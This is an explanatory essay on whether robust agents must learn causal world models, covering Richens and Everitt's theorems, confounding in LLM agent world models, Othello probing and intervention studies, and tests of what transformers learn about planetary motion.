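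The worker who believes that tax rises in a straight line with income would choose the wrong effort after starting to receive an extra 20 of unearned income. The best effort would fall to 40, because each further unit of income would be taxed at a higher rate. But the worker's model predicts the same rate as before, so without retraining the worker would stay at 50.

Berk-Nash equilibrium covers several of the earlier cases. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) points out that Spiegler's framework is a special case of it. If the true model is among those the learner considers, the learner ends up predicting correctly for the actions it takes, but it can still be wrong about the others, like the doctor who gave up on the new drug.

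### What the training data can reveal

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorem that transfer learning contains a hidden causal discovery problem. Policies with low regret under every shift determine an approximate causal network, so the data an algorithm used to derive them must determine it too. If two very different networks fit the data equally well, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under both.

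In the clinic, under do(X=0), wrongly treating everyone loses 0.20 per patient and wrongly treating no one loses 0.05. The safest policy for an algorithm that has only the unshifted records is to treat 20% of patients, which loses 0.04 per patient whichever way the arrow points. Even with unlimited records of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

Whether further data help depends on where they come from:

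- **Exploration** reveals the effects of the agent's own actions. The doctor could treat patients at random and learn how well treatment works, but since treatment doesn't change X or Y, this wouldn't reveal which condition causes the other.
- **Unlabelled data from a shifted environment** show the variables that the agent can observe but not the one it has to predict. Seeing only X is enough to find out whether Y causes X if the intervention changes Y, as in the earlier example. But if the intervention sets X, observing only X reveals nothing about its effect on Y.
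- **Interventional data** on both variables can settle the question directly. Among 50 patients under do(X=0), about 10 should have Y if X causes Y, and 22 or 23 if Y causes X. The chance of confusing the two networks is then only about 3%.

Assumptions can sometimes replace data, for instance when effects are known to take a particular mathematical form. But not every plausible assumption works. Researchers had conjectured that a model with the right arrows would need less data to adapt to a shift than one with the wrong arrows, so they could identify the true graph by comparing how fast models adapt. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* for a cause and an effect with K possible values each.

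If each variable can take K values, the correct model has to update only the cause's K parameters after an intervention on the cause, while the reversed model has to update K² + K. For K = 20, that is 20 parameters against 420, and the correct model usually adapted faster in simulations. After an intervention on the effect, however, the reversed model sometimes adapted faster, and with one natural way of generating the probabilities, it was faster on average. An agent that adapts quickly to a particular shift may therefore still have the causal direction wrong.

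These learners don't contradict the convergence theorem, because none of them is guaranteed to have low regret under every shift. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce an agent with low regret under every shift, even if training rewards good decisions and continues indefinitely.

### Language-model agents that learn from records

Agents based on large language models often use world models trained on records of past actions and results. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) shows that such a model can keep making errors when the agent acts, however well it fits the records. This happens if a factor missing from the model's data influenced both the recorded actions and their results.

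Suppose a shop's staff retried failed payments mainly for customers they knew to be reliable, and 90% of those payments went through. If an agent retries every failed payment, perhaps only 50% will go through. More records of the staff's retries would still show 90%. Song and Cai prove that in cases like this, even the best possible predictor trained on observation has a minimum error when the agent intervenes. In their linear model, this error grows with the square of the influence of the hidden factor, which here is the customers' reliability.

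Simulations confirmed this. As the hidden influence increased from zero to its highest setting, the mean squared error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309. The error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. When the models predicted further ahead, the gap between them rose from 1.259 to 4.764. The gap was smaller when the observed action was a good indicator of the hidden factor.

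Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, looks for causal links between parts of an environment, such as payment and shipping, by recording how one part responds when the agent changes another. The chance of finding a link depends on how often the agent takes the relevant action and how easily the system can detect the response. If each trial has a 20% chance of revealing a link, their bound implies that 27 trials per link are enough to find all of ten links with 95% probability. If the agent never takes the action, the system can't find the link however many trials it runs, and the doctor who abandoned the drug has the same problem. The guarantee doesn't limit how many false links the system adds, only how many real ones it misses.

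They then tested several kinds of agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and on customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| World model trained on observed sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure provided | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
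| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The observational world model did worse than no world model on two of the three sets of tasks. CausalCompose did best on all three, but we can't attribute the whole improvement to its causal model, because the system can also check an action's prerequisites and block actions likely to fail. Song and Cai describe these comparisons as diagnostic rather than precise rankings.

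Agents given the true causal structure did worse than CausalCompose throughout, and on the airline tasks they did worse even than agents with the observational model. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing that structure. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 guarantees that an accurate causal network contains enough information to find a good policy, but an agent with the network may still fail to find one.

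## Is the recovered model inside the agent, and what do trained networks show?

An agent can have an accurate causal network and still fail to find a good policy. An agent might also have a good policy for every shift without containing anything that looks like a causal network. Richens and Everitt would still say that this second agent has learned a causal model, because they count a policy as a model if it is "informationally equivalent" to one.

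### What informational equivalence means

The description of a shift can be treated as one of the inputs to the agent's policy. For an optimal agent, Theorem 1 shows how to derive the causal network from this policy and the utility function, and Theorem 3 shows how to derive an optimal policy from the network. Any question about associations or interventions that can be answered using the network can therefore also be answered by calculation from the policy.

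If an agent has some regret, its policy still determines an approximate network, but the network doesn't determine the policy, because many different policies keep regret below the same bound. For example, a doctor with a regret of up to 0.06 under do(X=0) can switch anywhere between 0.675 and 0.825, and no causal network determines where in that range the switch happens.

Informational equivalence also does not account for how hard the calculation is. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone who has memorised the number may not know them.

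### A doctor with a lookup table

Suppose a doctor at the clinic knows nothing about X or Y and follows a printed table. For each of the four measurements that the onlooker needs, the table lists "treat" or "do not treat" at every mixing probability q in steps of 0.001, which makes about 4,000 entries. An onlooker who questioned this doctor would recover the arrow from X to Y and every probability to within 0.02. By Richens and Everitt's definition, the doctor has learned the causal model.

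Many people would disagree that the recovered model is inside the agent. Having a world model usually means that some part of the agent represents the environment and that the agent consults this part when it decides. The theorem is only about behaviour. Similarly, a utility function inferred from someone's bets needn't be anything that the person's brain stores or calculates with. The onlooker also chooses the variables. A doctor who thinks only about whether patients "look like last year's successes" would still yield a network of X and Y if the onlooker asked about X and Y.

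The table is harder to update than a real model. Suppose the rate of Y in patients without X rises from 20% to 30%. A doctor with a causal network changes one number, and all the decisions that depend on it change too. In the table, the switching point for do(X=0) has to move from 0.750 to 0.857, so someone has to correct about 107 entries. The table also has no entries for the surgeon's operation, whereas a doctor with the network could work out when to operate.

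But, as with training data, the information someone used to get the entries right must have been enough to determine the network.

Size is another reason to doubt that agents in general rely on lookup tables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a table would need about 3.5 billion entries for the hard interventions alone, and more for mixtures of them. A causal network in which each variable has at most two parents needs at most 80 probabilities. An agent with limited memory that handles all these shifts must compute its decisions from something much smaller than the table. That makes some kind of internal model likely, though the theorem doesn't require it to look like a causal graph.

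### What the authors claim

The 2024 paper can be read as making a strong claim, because Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", although they define this as learning a causal model in their own sense. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues say more explicitly that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

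With that clarification, the objection is more a dispute about the word "model" than a refutation. The lookup table is a counterexample to the claim that every robust agent consults a model, but the paper doesn't make that claim.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* comes closer to a theorem about an agent's internal structure. It defines memory as any summary of past observations and actions such that the agent's decisions depend on the past only through that summary. In the earlier example, an agent that treated two histories alike when they called for opposite bets, at odds of 80 to 20, had an average regret of at least 0.375. If the average regret over pairs of histories is 0.01, the chance that a randomly drawn pair and bet will expose such a confusion is at most 2.7%. This chance approaches zero as regret does. If two agents remember exactly the distinctions that the bets require, their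 memories must be identical except for how the states are labelled.

However, a table that lists every history separately also meets this requirement. The theorem limits how much an agent can forget, but it doesn't show that the agent organises what it remembers as a model.

### The agent's own model or the true one

Savage's theorem and Halpern and Piermont's require only that a person's choices be consistent, so they recover what the person believes, whether or not it is true. Richens and his co-authors recover facts about the environment because they require the agent's choices to succeed.

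Richens and colleagues show that a small change turns their theorem into one about beliefs. Originally, the agent's chance of achieving each goal in the real environment had to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Suppose we instead calculate both chances from the agent's own model, M_A:

P(success under the agent's policy, according to M_A) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of success, according to M_A).

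The proof still works, and the same procedure now returns M_A with the same error bound. But we can no longer infer anything about the real environment from the result, because a doctor can meet the new condition by acting perfectly on either the reversed network or the true one.

This version requires less of the agent than Savage's axioms do. The axioms require a ranking of all the available actions and a degree of consistency that, according to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems lack. A policy shows only the agent's preferred action, and δ allows for poor planning. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

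It also leaves some ambiguity about whether the agent has a slightly false belief or has failed to act on a true one. Suppose a doctor faced with the usual mixture of do(X=0) and do(X=0, Y=1) switches at 0.80 instead of the optimal 0.75. If the doctor acts perfectly on their beliefs, they must believe that 25% of patients without X have Y. But a doctor who correctly believes that 20% do, and is slow to stop treating, could also switch at 0.80, and would lose at most 0.04 per patient by their own estimate.

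### Othello and the hidden board

To find out whether an agent contains a model, researchers have to examine the agent's internals. The best-known attempt used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recount how Li and colleagues trained a small language model in 2022 to predict the next Othello move from the moves so far, using about 140,000 real games and millions of artificial ones. The network never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the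 way to its output. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the activations of an untrained network.

Only nonlinear probes did this well, which raised the suspicion that the probes were computing part of the board state themselves. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network predicts the moves of both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour.

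A recent re-test, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), supports the second result better than the early linear probes for colour. It compares each probe with a baseline that guesses the board from where players placed discs, ignoring which discs were flipped. The linear probe for black and white scored about 74%, below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored almost 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

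A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers changed the activations that encode the board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This happened even with boards outside the range of the training games. Richens and Everitt concluded that the network was using a representation "much like a causal model".

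Richens and colleagues later warned that arguments of this kind risk being circular, because inferring a world model from such experiments requires assuming that the agent adapts its behaviour competently when someone intervenes on the model. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that does this for every intervention already has a causal model. The warning seems right about the assumption, but it doesn't seem to invalidate the measurements. If someone changes one square and the predicted moves change correctly, that is a finding about that square. The argument becomes circular only if we assume that the network would also respond correctly to changes nobody has tried.

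| Test | What it requires | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a model from the policy | Decisions under many shifts or goals | The behaviour contains the information | Whether any part of the agent works as a model |
| Probing activations | Access to the network, and labels for what the probe seeks | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it, and how much the probe works out for itself |
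| Changing activations | A way to alter what the network represents | The network uses the information in the cases tried | Whether it would respond correctly in other cases |

Probing can also succeed where recovery from the policy fails. An agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" for something that predicts how a state changes. An Othello board is only the state of the game, so a perfect map of it wouldn't by itself qualify. The network must also work out which discs each move turns over and which moves become legal.

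In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the network does this by trying to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers, these predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. Many of these neurons each detect one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to a certain square legal.

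They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with only 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions, but the network must have other ways of finding legal moves, since most moves kept at least a tenth of their original probability.

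These results fit a network that tracks the board accurately and then applies many special cases. The same Othello rule applies to every line on the board, but this network seems to have learned many local versions of it.

Yuan and Søgaard found a related weakness in seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of artificial games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. For models trained on real games, error rates rose from 3–14% to 22–37%. Yuan and Søgaard still regard their results as strong evidence that the models learn the board, because the internal representations of different models matched closely. But networks trained on the same games could also share the same shortcuts, so this similarity doesn't show that they learned the true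 rules.

### What a network carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for a world model without looking at activations. They gave a trained network a small amount of data about a new task and observed how it generalised. If the network has learned to represent Othello games by their boards, it should treat two games that have reached the same board alike, even if the moves came in a different order.

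They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, showed the network a few labelled games, and had it predict the labels of others. They scored how consistently it gave the same label to games with the same board, and how well it distinguished games with different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from scratch.

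| Type of network | Same board, from scratch | Same board, after Othello training | Different boards, from scratch | Different boards, after Othello training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The two scores need to be read together because a network that gives erratic answers will easily distinguish different boards. Training on Othello made four of the five networks more consistent about identical boards, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer, the type of network used in the earlier Othello studies, did not improve on either score.

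The networks tended to mistake one board for another that allows the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had apparently kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the other information about the board.

This is compatible with the probe results, because probes show what someone can extract from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the network relies on when it learns something new. Their result also agrees with the theorems. Predicting legal moves in ordinary games is a single task in a single environment, and the theorems don't imply that success at it requires a full model.

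In their other main experiment, they trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas from the transformer were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. In one sample, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law when a model was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

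Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it never fully learned this. The best linear reading of its internal coordinates gave an R² of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate a representation of distance for the network to learn a law that depends on it.

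When Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates with some noise added, what the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100 positions, a network encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one because, over short time steps, Newton's laws make it depend only on those two.

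The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so better performance in the familiar environment didn't go with a better model of the mechanism. The difference should matter after an intervention, such as a collision that suddenly changes a planet's speed. A network that uses only the last two positions can predict the new path once it has seen two positions from after the collision, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 will still be relying on the old orbit. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the mechanistic kind of model works in radically new conditions, but they didn't test this.

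### Language-model agents

Language models that act as agents are closer to the agents in the theorems, because they choose actions to reach goals. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Some versions learned only to complete tasks, while others first learned to predict what would happen after each action.

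| Training | Tasks like those in training | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 71.9% |
| Prediction rewarded for getting the meaning right, then tasks | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Prediction by imitating the exact text, then tasks | 66.4% | 55.2% |

Learning to predict the meaning of what happens next helped mainly with unfamiliar tasks, where a model of the environment should be most useful. Learning to reproduce the exact wording made the agent worse at everything.

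Xu and colleagues then edited the weight changes that task training had produced. In each layer, a weight change reads from certain features and writes to others. When they kept only the part that read from the 500 input directions most important for prediction, the agent still completed 83.6% of familiar tasks and 79.7% of unfamiliar ones. When they kept only the part that wrote to the 500 main output directions for prediction, it completed only 60.4% and 56.8%. Completing tasks therefore seems to draw on much the same information as predicting the environment, but to use it differently.

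The agent trained only on tasks performed worse when Xu and colleagues kept it from reading those input directions during task training. It seems to have learned to rely on features useful for prediction, although nobody had trained it to predict. This is some evidence that learning to act produces part of a world model inside the agent, as well as in its behaviour. The result doesn't show that the agent's predictions are right, or that it uses predictions to choose actions.

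An agent with access to a world model may still use it poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that a model given a simulator to help answer questions about images mostly used it to confirm a guess it had already made. If the guess was wrong, the simulator could reinforce it by producing a plausible scene that fitted it. The paper suggests that agents should simulate several possibilities and compare them with what they observe.

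### Does an explicit causal graph help?

If a network can hold causal information in any form, giving it a causal graph may add nothing. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* tested this with simulated agents that had to coordinate, for example by opening two doors in the right order or passing each other in a narrow corridor. Such settings produce many misleading correlations. If every car at a junction moves off when the light turns green, a model may treat one car's movement as the cause of its neighbour's.

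To break these correlations, the researchers made the agents act at random some of the time. They then trained models to predict the next state. Some models also received a causal graph, which an algorithm had inferred from the same data, as a guide to which inputs to rely on.

As the share of random actions rose, the inferred graphs became more accurate and so did the models' predictions for unfamiliar behaviour, with errors falling by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs went with better predictions, but this link disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness, because the random actions had improved both. When the models could observe everything, those without a graph did as well as those with one.

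This makes sense, because the graph came from the training data, so a model that observed the full state could learn the same information without it. The graph did help when the models could observe only part of the state, and when the researchers changed the layout of the environment. Models did worse with a deliberately corrupted graph than with no graph.

The graphs could also miss a cause. In one version of the task, a door opened three steps after an agent operated it. The algorithm found none of the true links when it looked back fewer than three steps, and about 60% of them when it looked back three or more.

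### Recovering a model from a large network

No one appears to have published an attempt to run either recovery procedure on a large trained model. Richens and Everitt tested theirs on simulated agents in two-variable environments, and Richens and colleagues tested theirs on agents with explicit models in a 20-state environment. We therefore don't know what causal model, if any, these procedures would find in a current language model.

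Richens and colleagues suggest starting with existing agents that can follow new sequences of sub-goals without further training, since their procedure uses goals of this kind. They propose recovering world models from these agents and using those models to find faults in the agents' behaviour.

A small version of Richens and Everitt's procedure would also be easy to try on a language model. Someone could describe the clinic, the utilities and a mixture of interventions, and ask the language model whether to treat. About 40 questions would be enough to find all four switching points to within 0.001, if the answers were consistent. If the description included the probabilities, the procedure would at best recover the description. If it omitted the probabilities and named real diseases, the procedure could recover what the language model believes about those diseases, provided that its answers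 were chosen to maximise the stated utilities. The onlooker would then have to compare the recovered network with medical data to check whether it was true.
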